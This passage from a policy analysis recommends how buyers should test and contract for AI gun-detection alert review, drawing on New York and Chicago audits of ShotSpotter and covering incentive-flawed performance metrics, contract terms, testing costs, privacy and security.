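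Someone other than the vendor should record what each alert showed: a threatening gun, a lawful gun, a replica, a harmless object, or something nobody could identify. The buyer should update the record if evidence appears later, which would answer the New York police's objection to counting only what officers find at the scene. If some alerts remain unresolved, the results should include two precision figures, one counting all the unresolved alerts as real guns and one counting none of them.

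The alert, the police dispatch and the officer's report should all carry the same number. Chicago's system was supposed to work this way, but in about 80% of the cases where the inspector general matched a street stop to an alert, officers had written only the last five digits of the ten-digit number.

The published results should list raw detections, confirmed alerts and rejections for each type of object, since analysts who reject nearly every umbrella may still mistake many phones for guns. The results should also separate guns that the software missed from guns that an analyst rejected, because those failures need different solutions.

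### What to put in the contract

New York's contract with ShotSpotter sets a performance target that can reward false alerts. The police department divides the number of alerts the company sends by the sum of those alerts and the shootings it missed or wrongly dismissed, so a false alert can raise the score. The target is 90%. If the company misses it in a borough for at least two months of a quarter, it owes a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees.

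False alerts improve this score. In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five, for a score of 78%. The company could have raised its score to 90% by sending 165 more alerts, even if fireworks had caused all of them. Nothing suggests that it did this, but the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* cites the audit's finding that the contract gives the company a significant incentive to over-report. Chicago's contract also penalized only missed gunfire, according to Max.

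The score is also a poor guide to how many shootings the system catches. The highest share of alerts confirmed as shootings in the auditors' sample was 20%. If that share applied to those 105 alerts, ShotSpotter caught 21 of 51 known shootings, or 41%.

A buyer of camera review should ask for these terms:

- The vendor classifies each alert by what the object turned out to be, whatever the analyst decided, and counts replicas and lawful guns separately.
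- Every promised percentage comes with its denominator, so that "5% false positives" has only one meaning.
- The customer receives monthly counts of raw detections, rejections and confirmed alerts, and can order the vendor to preserve images for a test.
- A tester whom the buyer chooses may run blind tests without telling the analysts, and any subcontractor that runs the review center must cooperate.
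- The vendor tells the buyer when it changes the software, the threshold or the analysts' instructions, and the buyer may then repeat the test.
- The vendor pays a penalty for missed guns and for false alarms, and the buyer can leave the contract after repeated failures.
- The buyer may publish the totals, and the vendor may not treat them as trade secrets.

The last term matters because SoundThinking argued in court for more than a year that its reviewers' manual was a trade secret. Max also cites a 2015 bulletin in which the company advised cities to refuse routine public-records requests about ShotSpotter.

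If the penalties for false alarms are too high, the vendor's analysts will start rejecting doubtful pictures that show real guns. The buyer could reduce this risk by setting a higher penalty for a missed gun and exempting from penalties a limited number of alerts that the analyst labels as unclear.

A single school has little power to demand any of this and may go a year without a visible gun, but a state has that power. A center's analysts usually serve many customers, so one good test could inform all of them.

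### Cost, privacy and security

Even a $100,000 test would equal only about 4% of Baltimore County's $2.6 million contract, though vendors may object to the expense. Analysts would need about 17 hours to review 6,000 test pictures at ten seconds each. Two outside reviewers would need 50 hours in total if each checked 3,000 pictures at 30 seconds per picture. Setting up the fictional customer and matching police records would probably cost more than either group's time. Testers could send about 67 pictures a day over 90 days and pause whenever real detections began to pile up.

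Privacy is a harder problem, because a test would keep pictures of innocent people, many of them children, for longer. The vendor could blur faces before outsiders see the pictures, since a face rarely helps identify a gun. It could also delete the pictures when the test ends, and delete those that no tester will examine sooner, keeping only the counts. Some students' pictures would still stay on file for a few extra months, so schools should tell families about the test beforehand.

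Officials may also say that the results would help an attacker, as the Seminole County schools' lawyer did when he withheld alerts. Totals would reveal very little, though, and the New York auditors wrote that nothing in the figures they wanted published was "inherently confidential". Hit rates for each type of gun are more sensitive, because an attacker could learn which guns the analysts tend to miss. The state could publish the overall hit rate and share those rates only with buyers who agree to keep them secret.
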